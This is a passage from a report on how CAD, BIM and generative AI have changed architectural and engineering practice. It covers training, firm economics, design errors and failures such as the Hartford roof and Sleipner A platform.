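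Ullman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Waldron and Waldron, who briefly showed people a drawing of a mechanical assembly and asked them to reproduce it. Undergraduates remembered lines, graduate students remembered objects such as gears, and practising engineers remembered groups of parts that worked together. Drafting may have helped the engineers see drawings this way, but their years of designing and building things may have helped too.

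None of the five engineers in the main study used CAD, so the study can't show how CAD affects design thinking. Ullman and colleagues suspected that a computer would have slowed an eight-second sketch enough to interrupt the engineer's thoughts, but they didn't test this. The engineers also varied widely in their use of drawing instruments. Two used them for nearly all their drawing, and another used none.

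CAD mainly replaced drafting, so it did not directly take away sketching, the kind of drawing these engineers used most when thinking. Engineering schools had never taught much sketching anyway. Ullman and colleagues found only a few pages on it in each of three typical drawing textbooks.

### Did CAD make people worse at thinking about designs?

In *Computer-Aided Design Versus Sketching*, Veisz, Namouz and colleagues (2012) watched four final-year engineering students work on a 17-week project for an industrial sponsor. The students used CAD from the start. It helped them little while they were choosing a concept, but clearly helped once the design became concrete. The study observed real work, but it had no second team that sketched first, so we can't tell whether sketching would have led to a better design.

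For *Impact of CAD Tools on Creative Problem Solving in Engineering Design*, Robertson and Radcliffe (2009) observed a small engineering team and then surveyed CAD users online. They examined one benefit, that CAD helps people see and explain ideas, and three possible harms. "Premature fixation" is when a designer sticks to an early idea because a detailed model is so much work to change. "Circumscribed thinking" is when people design whatever the software makes easy. "Bounded ideation" is when long hours of CAD leave people less motivated and less creative.

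The survey gave some support to these ideas. Fixation is especially easy to believe, because parametric modelling lets a designer change a length instantly, while a new concept may require rebuilding the model. Respondents described their habits, their attitudes and what they would do in imaginary situations, but the survey did not measure how good their designs were.

*Simulation and Its Discontents* (Sherry Turkle, 2009) draws on fieldwork at MIT that began in the 1980s. Architecture teachers there wanted to protect hand drawing, and civil engineers wanted students to keep analysing structures themselves. They worried that students would trust the screen and lose their feel for real buildings. The fieldwork is good evidence of what experienced teachers noticed and feared, but it didn't test whether they were right. Lawson's verdict that CAD had done little for architects' creativity was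 also expert judgement.

The case that CAD damaged design thinking rests mostly on opinion, though the opinion of people who knew the work well. These people mostly agreed that CAD is a poor tool for working out first ideas. But a designer can avoid that problem by sketching first and using CAD later, as Trushell's architects in Edinburgh did.

### Drawing leaves the curriculum

*Is High Sketching Proficiency Still an Advantage?* (Islas Munoz, Lozano Robledo and Novoa Munoz, 2025) describes how many design schools chose to teach three-dimensional CAD instead of sketching as CAD became popular from the late 1980s. They did so because employers wanted it and it was cheaper to teach at a time when universities were cutting costs. Some people had expected computers to free up time for drawing lessons, but CAD training took that time as well.

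By about 2000, researchers were complaining that students drew and visualised poorly, and that many schools also taught CAD badly. Complaints about drawing and observation don't show that graduates designed worse products or buildings. Testing that would require judges to compare designs by graduates from before and after drawing lessons changed, without knowing which were which. Even then, the schools would have changed in other ways too.

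Licensing exams moved away from drawing too. In the United States, would-be architects had to solve a long building design problem by hand until 1997, when the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards moved its exam to computers. Candidates then drew solutions to shorter problems in simple exam software, until a new version of the exam dropped the drawing problems in 2016. Evidently the boards thought they could test knowledge of buildings without asking anybody to draw one, but people may still need to draw to acquire that knowledge.

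American schools could take this risk partly because graduates still made drawings during their internships. If AI makes those drawings instead, graduates may not get the practice at school or at work.

### Architecture students with AI

Most architecture students seem to be teaching themselves to use AI. *Gen-AI-tecture* (Kapsalis, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly 70 percent used AI tools on their own and more than 95 percent had received no formal teaching about AI.

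Kapsalis also ran two 90-minute sessions at the University of Derby, each planned for five to eight students. The students designed a bedroom with an image generator and then used it to alter pictures of a living room. Kapsalis concludes that the tool made them more creative and confident, and made it easier for different kinds of students to take part. These conclusions rest on the students' opinions straight after the session, and nobody tested what they could do without the tool.

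Gül, Delikanlı and colleagues (2025), in *Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios*, followed students at Istanbul Technical University for much longer. They ran AI-assisted design studios over three semesters, and the first met for eight hours a week for 14 weeks. But they mainly asked students how creative they felt. The first group had chosen a studio that advertised its use of AI, so they were probably keener on AI than their classmates.

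Kapsalis cites a controlled studio project by Alamasi and colleagues in which AI improved students' performance by 14 percent, particularly in form and appearance. But the students used AI during the project, so the gain doesn't show whether they would design a better building on their own.

Islas Munoz and colleagues asked whether people who draw well still have an advantage when AI makes the finished pictures. Six people had three hours to design a small self-driving car for the year 2040. Each sketched a side view, and the AI tool Vizcom turned it into realistic images and a rough 3D model. The participants then sketched over the model and used Vizcom again to produce the final views.

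Only one of the six participants had training in drawing vehicles, and that person's final car followed their own ideas. Of the other five, two kept their own ideas, while three ended up with cars whose features came mostly from the AI. Islas Munoz and colleagues conclude that drawing skill helps designers stay in charge.

This is plausible, but the trained participant was also one of the researchers. Three more years of design school may have mattered as much as drawing skill, since the paper's example of someone losing control to the AI is a first-year student and its examples of people keeping control are fourth-year students. The researchers had not yet asked vehicle designers to judge the cars, so the person who kept their own idea may not have had the best one.

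### What can people do once the AI is gone?

A better way to measure learning is to let people work with AI and then test them without it. Researchers have done this with programmers, lawyers and school pupils, but the research on design schools covered in this report doesn't include such a comparison.

 

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

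The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, much as the junior had to redraw the window. Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| What participants asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
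| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked for explanations scored far higher on the quiz than people who asked only for code, and took only a few minutes longer. But the groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may simply have asked better questions. They took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later.

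*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a much longer trial, in which the economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Lawyers with AI wrote better drafts, by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The larger gain would move an average lawyer ahead of about 65 percent of colleagues. The attorneys who scored the drafts did not know who had used AI.

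The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) describes an experiment in which lawyers worked with or without AI, then all corrected a patent draft without it. Those who had used AI did better overall, by 0.32 standard deviations. Seniors who had used it did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors in the control group, but juniors showed no average gain, although AI had improved their earlier drafts the most. More juniors in the AI group did well, and more did badly, than among juniors in the control group, so AI may have helped some of them learn and hindered others.

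The result for juniors is uncertain. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that 24 juniors took the final test, 7 of them in the control group. Google also paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and 42 of the 133 lawyers did not complete everything. Autor still took the result seriously enough to warn young professionals about an "illusion of competence", Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

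The design of the AI tool also affects learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises an experiment in high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Pupils with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got grades that were 48 percent higher in practice but 17 percent lower in exams taken without it. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial with about 100 of the school's students, in which AI improved their summaries of legal material by 50 to 70 percent. When all the students then analysed a client's problem without AI, those who had used it earlier still did better. However, they seem to have started the analysis with better summaries, which would help with that client even if their legal skills had not improved. A fairer test of learning would have given them a new client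 and new material.

Yao studied a longer period, using the records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among programmers who did not appear in elite contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less, by about 6 percent of the average gain. Those who did appear in such contests showed no significant slowdown. Yao attributes this to qualifying rounds without AI, which select people who use it to learn. Weaker learners may rely on AI more, in which case AI would not be the cause of their slower progress.

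### Is checking a good replacement for drawing?

When CAD arrived, juniors who stayed in the office went from drawing by hand to drawing on a computer. They still had to decide where the waterproof layer went, and a senior still corrected them. Some probably learned more than before, because CAD could broaden their jobs, as it did for Trushell's technicians in Edinburgh. The bigger loss was the route by which drafters had become designers.

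If AI does the drawing, the obvious alternative is for juniors to learn by checking its work, such as looking for mistakes in a window it has drawn. This could teach a lot, because a junior might see 20 details in the time it once took to draw one. But juniors have to know why rain runs back under a sill before they can spot a detail that would let this happen.

The experiments give some reason to worry about this. The patent lawyers' final test was a checking task, and three months of using AI did not make the juniors better at it on average. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were furthest behind at finding errors. But neither experiment trained people by having them check AI's work under a senior's supervision, so checking might still teach well if properly organised.

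Surgical robots, which were not generative, caused a similar problem. Yao cites research by Beane on how the robots put the expert at the controls and left trainees with less to do. The usual ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found their own ways to practise. Learning with computers went better in chess, where the computer replaced the opponent and the player still had to find the moves. In a study by Gaessler and Piezunka that Yao also cites, training against computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

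An architecture firm could copy the chess players by having a junior draw the window first and then compare it with the AI's version. The junior could ask the AI to explain any differences, and a senior could correct them both. AI would then add to the junior's practice instead of replacing it. A firm doesn't need to wait for a trial showing that this works before trying it, but it should test its juniors without AI now and then.

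The main obstacle to letting juniors practise drawing is probably cost. Suppose a junior takes six hours to draw a set of window details at $40 an hour, and a drafter would take four hours at $50. The junior costs $240 and the drafter $200, so the firm pays an extra $40 for the junior's practice. If AI eventually makes the same details for $10, that practice costs an extra $230. (A senior checks the work in all three cases, so that cost makes no difference.) Firms used to train juniors on work they had to pay somebody to do anyway. With good enough AI, they would have to pay for the training separately, and a junior might leave as soon as they got a licence.

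## How did CAD change design firms?

Whether a firm can afford to train juniors depends partly on how it organises and charges for its work, and CAD affected both. When terminals were expensive, firms put them in separate rooms with dedicated staff. Once computers were cheap, architects had them on their own desks and did more of the drawing themselves. BIM was then supposed to move much of the work to an earlier stage of each project, but nearly all American firms still divide projects into the same phases.

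### From the computer room to every desk

*Reconstructing the Impacts of Computers on Practice and Education* (Andia, 2002) draws on interviews at more than 140 firms and universities, mainly in the United States and Japan. It divides the spread of CAD through American offices into three periods.

From 1974 until the mid-1980s, only a few very large firms had CAD. A seat cost between $50,000 and $200,000, and a separate department with its own programmers ran the system. Some firms, such as Skidmore, Owings & Merrill and HOK, wrote their own software. Even these firms used CAD on only 5 to 10 percent of their projects.

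In the second half of the 1980s, personal computers replaced the big systems, and firms hired CAD operators to use them. An architect drew the design by hand, and then an operator drew it again on the computer. If the architect took ten hours and the operator four, the firm paid for 14 hours, and it saved time only if the drawing changed later. Firms with computers typically used them to draw 10 to 20 percent of their projects in this period.

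Firms then noticed that they were paying for the same drawing twice and gave the computers to the architects. Clients sped up the change around 1990, when most institutional and corporate clients began to require final drawings as digital files, so managers had to train the whole office. By 1995, most large and medium-sized American firms made at least 75 percent of their drawings with CAD. Small firms found the move to personal computers easier because they had no expensive older system to give up.

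Andia admits that these periods overlap and that the scheme simplifies what happened. His percentages are best read as rough estimates. But the sequence fits the employment figures, in which drafters' losses were greatest after 1989.

Cheap computers also let firms start using them without much of a plan. *Computer-Aided Architects* describes Flower and Samios, an Australian practice that adopted computers bit by bit to deal with immediate problems. People's roles and skills changed first, then the structure of the firm, then the way managers ran it, and finally its business strategy. Each step was small and separate, so a failure would not have threatened the firm.

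### One computer, two kinds of firm

A practice that bought a shared system around 1980 had to decide in advance who would own it and who would use it. The two Scottish practices that Trushell studied made opposite decisions.

Reiach and Hall, which had 35 technical staff, built CAD into its existing practice. It shared the system with a neighbouring engineering firm, Blyth and Blyth, which paid 30 percent of the cost for 30 percent of the computer's time. Reiach and Hall kept its project teams and offered training to any technical staff who wanted it. A partner also learned to use the system, so at least one of the people who controlled the money knew its problems first-hand.

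The firm particularly wanted to avoid having a "high priest", a single expert everyone else depended on, but one associate ended up in that role. He lived 30 metres from the office and often came in on evenings and weekends to check that the plotter was running. At first, if a program went wrong while he was on holiday, hardly anyone could use the machine until he came back. Others gradually learned enough to manage without him.

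The engineers benefited less from the arrangement. They had too little computer time at some stages of the hospital project and felt like "poor relations" because the architects knew the system much better. Structural parts also repeated less often than doors or rooms, so the engineers found it quicker to finish most of their drawings by hand. They decided to use CAD only on large, repetitive projects with Reiach and Hall.

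In Glasgow, the five senior partners of Baxter Clark and Paul set up a separate partnership, Computer Graphic Design, to do only computer drawing. One reason was a new British tax law that let partners deduct the start-up costs of a new business from their earlier earnings. They also thought other architects would hesitate to send drawings to a rival practice, but might use a bureau with a different name.

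The bureau did well commercially, with turnover more than 50 percent above budget in its second year. It drew for engineers, public bodies, other architects and, unexpectedly, graphic artists. It also sold advice and training to other CAD users.

But none of the five partners could operate the computer. They made the investment decisions, and the two associates who ran the bureau had little influence over those decisions at first. The bureau treated Baxter Clark and Paul like any other client, which made it harder for the two firms to cooperate. It also needed complete information before it could draw anything, and charged clients for waiting time if the information came late.

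Trushell thought the partners' distance from the work might be a "fatal flaw". That seems harsh for a business that was beating its budget, especially as the associates' influence was growing. The bureau suited a time when few offices had CAD but many occasionally needed it. Once every architect could have a computer, they had much less reason to send ordinary drawings to a separate firm.

Some other evidence suggests that it helps when the people in charge use computers themselves. *Architectural Practices and Their Use of IT*, a survey in Cape Town, found that many practices doubted whether computers reduced their running costs, but those whose principals used computers were more positive. These are opinions, though, and principals who like computers may judge them more favourably. In O'Connell and Spencer's case studies, each office's values seemed to determine whether it saw CAD mainly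 as a drawing tool, a way to communicate or a way to involve a building's future users.

### New posts and new bills

Each Scottish firm created a post for someone to look after the computer. The administrator in Edinburgh ordered paper and pens, booked people's sessions, kept records and dealt with repairs. The person in each post soon left to become a programmer. Neither firm could offer programming work, because the suppliers did not let users change the software.

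The firms also had to keep spending after the first purchase. Between July 1980 and October 1981, the Edinburgh consortium spent £46,000 on a better processor, more storage, another terminal and air conditioning. Trushell describes this as a "financial treadmill", although the sums were small for firms of that size.

The choice of supplier also limited whom a firm could work with. Trushell counted 20 drafting systems on sale in Britain in early 1982 and says that no two were compatible. An engineer who worked with five architects might have had to learn five systems. The large American firms had written their own systems instead, but Andia reports that these became obsolete when better packages for personal computers came out.

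### Did BIM move the work forward?

BIM promised a bigger change, to the order in which people do the work. The usual way to explain it is the MacLeamy curve, which Patrick MacLeamy of HOK presented in 2004. It's a diagram with four lines, plotted against the stages of a project:

- The ability to influence a building's cost falls as the project goes on.
- The cost of changing the design rises.
- In traditional practice, design effort peaks late, while architects prepare the construction documents.
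- With BIM, design effort should peak earlier, while changes are still cheap.

Moving the accessible toilet in a clinic extension takes a few minutes on an early sketch. Later in the design, the same change means revising the plumbing, the walls and the door schedule. Once the floor is in, the builder has to break it up. If the architect and engineers model the building in detail early on, they should notice that the toilet needs to move before the change gets expensive.

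In the lecture *Patrick MacLeamy's Value Curve*, MacLeamy argues that up to 75 percent of the time and resources in traditional practice go to tasks other than design. The idea behind his curve is older than building information modeling (BIM). Davis, who discussed the curve while writing a doctorate on flexible design models, traces it to a 1976 article on construction costs by Boyd Paulson. Davis wrote that people should treat the curve as "a diagram rather than a statement of fact" because, as far as he knew, nobody had measured it for architects.

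Davis also questioned whether architects should decide everything earlier if changes get more expensive as a project goes on. They could instead make late changes cheaper. With a good parametric model, an architect might leave some decisions open until just before construction. Davis admitted that this was mostly an aspiration, since parametric models still needed a lot of work at the start and often turned out to be inflexible.

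In *Demystifying construction project time-effort distribution curves*, Lu, Fung and colleagues later tested MacLeamy's idea on two public housing projects in Hong Kong. They measured effort by payments and priced time sheets, adjusted for floor area and inflation.

| | With BIM | Without BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of design stage | 22 months | 31 months |
| Design spending per square metre | HK$321 | HK$220 |
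| When design spending peaked | 19% of the way through the project | 41% of the way through |
| All spending per square metre, 85% of the way through | HK$6,598 | HK$7,089 |

The BIM project spent 46 percent more on design than the other project, and that spending peaked earlier. When it was 85 percent complete, it had cost 7 percent less than the other had at the same point. This is roughly what MacLeamy predicted, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the extra design work paid for itself.

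It would not be accurate to treat two buildings as proof of that.

The agreed construction price per square metre was about 5 percent lower for the BIM building, even before adjusting for inflation. Clearer drawings may have encouraged lower bids, but the building may also have been simpler or the builders more eager for work. The BIM project was unfinished, and its design spending had two later peaks almost as high as the first, so the design effort had not simply shifted earlier.

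*Demystifying the time effort distribution curves in construction* also compares two public housing projects, one of them with BIM, but finds that the real curves had little similarity to MacLeamy's. Scale may be one reason for the mismatch. Design costs so little compared with construction that Lu and colleagues also saw no resemblance until they enlarged the design stage.

Pereira complains more generally that studies of BIM rely on questionnaires after a project has ended or on software tests outside the office. Late changes almost certainly cost more, but how much BIM saves by moving work earlier in a project is still uncertain.

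### Who pays for the earlier work?

When BIM shifts work to earlier stages of a project, architects can end up doing work before they are paid for it. For example, a contract with a $100,000 fee might let the architect bill $35,000 by the end of design development. If a firm using BIM has done half the work by then, it is $15,000 short until the next payment, and may never recover the money if the client cancels. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend paying a larger share of the fee at the design stage.

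The total amount of design work may rise too. In Hong Kong, the housing authority paid for the extra design work and benefited from any savings in construction. But an architect on a fixed fee would bear the extra cost while the client or builder kept the savings.

BIM also gave consultants and contractors new tasks. The Hong Kong authority hired a consultant to build the architectural model. The contractor had to produce five animations of the construction sequence, which helped the team find clashes early. But the authority still used the traditional method, in which contractors bid to build a finished design.

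Integrated project delivery goes further by having the client, designer and builder sign one contract and share the risks and rewards, so the builder can advise on the design from the start. Andia describes a similar change at Frank Gehry's office, which sometimes brought in contractors early and sent its digital models straight to the firms that cut the stone and metal.

Trushell had expected a shared computer model to replace the architect at the centre of the design team, and engineers and surveyors to work directly from it. Incompatible systems and offices in different cities hindered this. Many people thought the team should work in one building, but the architect Andrew Mirrylees objected that "coordination is where the mind is, not where the bum is".

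In AIA's *ABI March 2026* (2026), a survey of American firm leaders, 97 percent said they still worked through the old phases in the usual order. Of these, 35 percent said preparing construction documents took less time than five years earlier, as MacLeamy would expect. But a third said design development had also become shorter, and 61 percent said the construction phase took longer. These answers are about the length of each phase, not the hours of work in it, so they are only a weak test of MacLeamy's curve.

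### Firm size and drawings made elsewhere

El Moussaoui's claim that CAD let small practices compete with large ones is plausible, but there is little sign that BIM later changed the balance. According to AIA's *The latest insights from the 2024 Firm Survey Report*, the shares of billings going to small, midsize and large American firms barely changed between 2005 and 2015. AIA links the more recent changes to the pandemic and the upheaval in construction that followed. Many individual firms could still have grown or failed while the shares held steady.

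Large firms do have one lasting advantage. AIA (2021) notes that most, if not all, of them set aside resources to develop their technology, while practising architects often lack the time to do so.

CAD also made it easier to send drawings to another firm or country. The Glasgow bureau learned early that wages could matter more than computers. It gave up on detailed steelwork drawings because firms with low-paid draughtsmen could make them by hand for less. Once computers were cheap, a drawing office in a low-wage country could have both CAD and low-paid draughtsmen.

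Figures on how much drawing work went abroad are scarce, but an example shows how sending it there could save money. Suppose a set of drawings takes 100 hours. A local drafter at $40 an hour would cost $4,000. A drafter abroad at $12 an hour would cost $1,200, plus another $1,200 for an architect at $60 an hour to spend 20 extra hours explaining and checking the work. The total would be $2,400, saving the firm $1,600.

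If better software makes both drafters three times as fast, the local drawings cost about $1,330 and the foreign ones $1,600, because the architect still spends the same extra hours explaining and checking the foreign work. Faster software can therefore bring drawing work back to local drafters, unless it also speeds up the explaining and checking. AI requires similar extra work to a distant drawing office, since somebody still has to write the request and check the drawings.

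### What is AI changing inside firms?

Small firms have taken up AI much sooner than they took up CAD. Most small offices could not afford CAD until the personal computer arrived. Croft and Benz report that 63 percent of smaller British practices use AI, compared with 84 percent of medium-sized practices and more than 90 percent of those with at least 50 staff. Large practices are further ahead in controlling how staff use AI, with 56 percent having a written AI policy, compared with 19 percent of all practices.

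Large firms can also buy technology that small ones can't. AIA's *Will AI change billing forever?* reports that the engineering company AECOM bought an AI firm, Consigli, for $390 million in November 2025. Some people in the industry fear that such investments will let large firms bid for more work and squeeze out smaller rivals. The history of CAD gives some reason to doubt this, since cheap packages overtook the systems that large firms had written for themselves. AECOM's advantage may last longer if it trains its software on project data that nobody else has.

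A small firm that subscribes to AI depends on its supplier in other ways. The Edinburgh practice could have kept using its old computer without buying upgrades, but a supplier of online AI can raise the price or withdraw a model, and the firm may have to send it confidential drawings. A firm can avoid some of this dependence by running a model on its own servers, as Anand and colleagues' cheap code-checking model allows, but this takes technical skill.

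AI also creates a problem for firms that charge by the hour. If a job takes 100 hours at $150 an hour, the client pays $15,000. If AI saves 20 of those hours, the firm earns $3,000 less. With a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving until competitors offer a lower price. An AECOM executive says that clients are increasingly asking to move towards fixed fees.

Fee competition was also one reason both Scottish practices bought CAD. They expected the government to end the profession's mandatory fee scale, and wanted to handle more projects at lower fees. AIA quotes a British architect who today wants the industry to coordinate fees so that firms don't undercut each other, which seems similar to the old scale.

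Fees are already under pressure, but AI may not be the cause. In AIA's *ABI January 2026* (2026), 56 percent of American firm leaders said that negotiating fees was harder than two years before. By March, the value of new design contracts had fallen for 25 months in a row, which would make negotiations harder even without AI.

There is no clear evidence so far that AI has caused widespread staff cuts, according to CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026), a summary of the RIBA survey, but 59 percent of practices expect it to reduce staff across the profession. Workplace Insight's *UK architects embrace AI more and more, although concerns about creativity remain* reports that only 18 percent of architects expected job losses a year earlier, though the question may have been different.

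In another survey of design and construction firms, reported in BD+C's *AEC report reveals firms are in the throes of AI transition*, a much lower 13 percent expected AI to reduce their workforce. People may find it easier to imagine job cuts across a profession than in their own office, as the architects in Trushell's study apparently did.

AI has not changed the order of work much either. In a survey of American firms, 3 percent had abandoned the traditional phases. Of those, 30 percent, or about 1 percent of all the firms surveyed, said that technology had changed how they worked.

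New jobs may appear before old ones disappear. AIA raises the possibility that firms will hire less qualified people as "prompt engineers" instead of young architects. The CAD operators of the 1980s are a discouraging precedent for that job. An architect had to work out the design before an operator could enter it, and firms stopped paying operators to do this once architects could use the computer themselves.

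## Which errors did CAD remove, and which did it introduce?

CAD and BIM made some drawing mistakes rarer, but they also made it easier for a wrong design to look right. When a CAD operator redrew an architect's sketch, the sheet came out neat whether or not the design worked. Analysis software also made it easier for wrong calculations to look right, and two of the best-known structural failures of the computer era happened partly because engineers trusted its results too much.

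### Six ways to get a design wrong

The table sorts design errors by how they arise, with examples from the clinic extension.

| How the error arises | Example | Effect of software |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in drawing | One sheet still shows the old position of a door | Rarer, because one change can update every sheet |
| Clash between drawings | A duct runs through a steel beam | Rarer on site, because BIM can find it first |
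| Copied detail that doesn't fit | A window detail comes from a job with thicker walls | More tempting, because copying takes seconds |
| Wrong assumption in an analysis model | The model treats a brick wall as concrete | An old error, but now harder to see |
| Incompatible files | The engineer's program drops part of the architect's model | New |
| Result accepted because it looks finished | Nobody questions a neat 40-page printout | More likely |

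CAD reduced slips, but it made some of those that remain harder to catch. On paper, a checker could catch a mistake when two sheets disagreed. Drawings generated from one BIM model nearly always agree, so if the architect types in the wrong door width, every plan and schedule repeats it.

### How much did BIM reduce clashes and rework?

The productivity ratios from the early 1980s measure hours, not mistakes, so they can't show whether the first CAD systems made drawings more accurate. The evidence on BIM is better because researchers have studied rework, which is work a builder has to do again.

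*Exploring the linkages between the adoption of BIM and design error reduction* cites an estimate that rework caused by design errors could add around 16 percent to the original contract value. It also notes that nobody had yet shown with real data that BIM reduced this cost.

*Effect of BIM on Rework in Construction Projects in Singapore* (2019) compared projects with and without BIM. The BIM projects had less rework, and it did less damage to cost and schedule. They had significantly less rework from design errors and omissions, and from changes made by the owner or designer. But projects were not randomly assigned to use BIM. Better-organised firms may have adopted it sooner, and they would probably have had less rework anyway.

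The largest reported savings are estimates based on what might have happened if design errors had not been caught early. In *Cost-benefit analysis of BIM-enabled design clash detection & resolution*, Chahrour, Hafeez and colleagues studied a rail tunnel that met a boulevard with an underground car park. A BIM team built 3D models from the designers' flat drawings, looked for overlapping parts, and priced each clash. It estimated that finding the clashes early had saved 20 percent of the contract value.

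This figure assumes that nobody would have noticed any of the clashes before construction. Chahrour and colleagues list earlier studies that assumed conventional methods would avoid 33 or 75 percent of the cost of clashes, which would reduce BIM's own saving to about 13 or 5 percent. Even 5 percent is a lot of money on a large project. However, the lead researcher works for HOCHTIEF ViCon, which sells BIM services, so an independent estimate would be more convincing.

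Reviewing the results of clash detection also takes time. Chahrour and colleagues put the share of false alarms at about 50 percent. If a program lists 1,000 clashes and someone spends five minutes on each, the 500 false ones take about 42 hours. The program may also list one mistake many times, for example at every point where a pipe runs inside a column.

Clash detection can find a duct that runs through a beam, but it doesn't check whether the beam is strong enough. Some researchers have argued that it also encourages designers to be careless, because they expect the software to catch their mistakes later. Love, Edwards and colleagues (2011) argued more broadly in *Design error reduction* that advocates of BIM had overlooked why designers make errors.

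### The Hartford roof: a model with missing bars

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under heavy snow early on 18 January 1978. About 5,000 basketball fans had left a few hours before, and nobody was hurt. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes what went wrong, drawing on the report by the city's investigators, Lev Zetlin Associates.

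The roof was a space frame, a deep lattice of steel bars, measuring about 91 by 110 metres. The engineers had chosen an unusual design to save money and used analysis software to check that it was safe. Their computer model included only the main bars, not the smaller ones that braced the top layer, and it applied the roof's weight only at the main joints.

This mattered because a long bar under compression can bow sideways and give way long before the steel itself crushes. Engineers call this buckling. For a slender bar, the load that causes it is

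*P* = π²*EI* / *L*²

Here *E* is the stiffness of the steel, *I* depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and *L* is the length between braces. According to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, the designers assumed that braces held the top bars every 4.57 metres. The braces on the outer bars prevented movement in only one direction, so those bars could bow the other way over their full 9.14 metres. Doubling *L* divides *P* by four, so a bar expected to carry 100 tonnes would have buckled at 25.

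The software's calculations may have been correct, but they could not reveal a weakness in bracing that the model omitted. The investigators concluded that a model with the missing bars and loads would have shown the problem.

The engineers also had plenty of warning. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors reported that parts of it sagged too much. After jacks lifted the frame into place, it sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected.

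They could have used simple arithmetic to test whether extra weight explained why the frame sagged twice as much as predicted. The frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot, compared with their estimate of 18. In an ordinary elastic calculation, sag grows in proportion to load, so the extra weight would have increased the sag by only 28 percent. The frame must have been much less stiff than the model, and somebody should have gone back to check the bracing.

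An independent engineer would probably have found the mistake too. Hartford usually required an outside review for projects of this size but did not require one here, and the construction manager refused to pay for a structural engineer to inspect the work.

Investigators disagreed about how the collapse began. A second firm thought the bars had twisted instead of bowing sideways, and a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard. But both engineering firms found gross design errors, and the roof fell under about half the load it should have been able to carry.

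### Sleipner A: half the force was missing

On 23 August 1991, a Norwegian contractor was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord to test it. Workers heard a loud bang and then rushing water. The base sank within 18 minutes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991).

*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains the failure, which the design firm had hired Collins and Vecchio to investigate. The platform's base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, with small triangular gaps, called tricells, between them. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with water, and their walls had to withstand its pressure. One wall broke when the water was about 65 metres deep.

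The engineers had used finite element analysis with 23,000 elements. Near the ends of the tricell walls, it gave only 53 percent of the true shear force, the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next. A report from the research institute SINTEF traces the error to the way the elements approximated the tricell in NASTRAN, a popular analysis program.

The total shear was easy to estimate without any elements. If water presses evenly on a wall that spans between two supports, each support carries half the load:

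*V* = *pL* / 2

At a depth of 65 metres, the water pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. If the wall spans 4 metres, for example, each end must carry about 1,300 kilonewtons per metre of height. A computer result of 690 would leave out nearly half of the water's force. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise based on the accident, points out that an engineer can often predict from experience where such forces will be greatest.

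Statoil, the platform's operator, found two errors besides the shear error. A steel bar across the corner of the tricell was too short, and the engineers had not designed the joint separately from the walls. Statoil concluded that correcting the forces alone would not have made the design safe. The formula in the concrete code that the engineers used also greatly overestimated the wall's strength, predicting that it would hold until the water was 120 metres deep.

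Collins and Vecchio calculated that a bar about half a metre longer would have let the wall withstand roughly another 20 metres of water. That would have been enough to survive the planned test at 70 metres, but not to meet the normal safety margin, which required 105 metres.

The engineers checked some of the work by hand, but they let the software identify the critical places to check. Because it had underestimated the force and overestimated the strength, it did not pick the ends of the tricell walls. The project's expensive and very formal quality procedures also missed the mistakes. It would have been better for an experienced engineer to choose the places to check before seeing the computer's results.

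Engineers designed the replacement mostly without computers. Every day of delay cost perhaps $1 million, and correcting the software would have taken too long, so they went back to the slide-rule methods they had used for the first such platforms 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole base and the contractor had built most of it.

Hand calculation is not always safer, however. Collins and Vecchio's computer analysis predicted that the original wall would fail at 62 metres, very close to the depth at which it actually failed, while the design code's simple formula was wrong by almost a factor of two.

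### The Airbus A380: wires that did not reach

The Airbus A380's wiring problems came from modelling software, not structural analysis. When workers installed the wiring, some bundles would not bend where they should and others were too short.

In a speech that FlightGlobal (2006) published, the chief executive, Christian Streiff, said that each aircraft had 530 kilometres of cable, 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors. He blamed the use of incompatible software to design the wiring in the front and rear of the fuselage, and said that the planned routes did not match the real aircraft.

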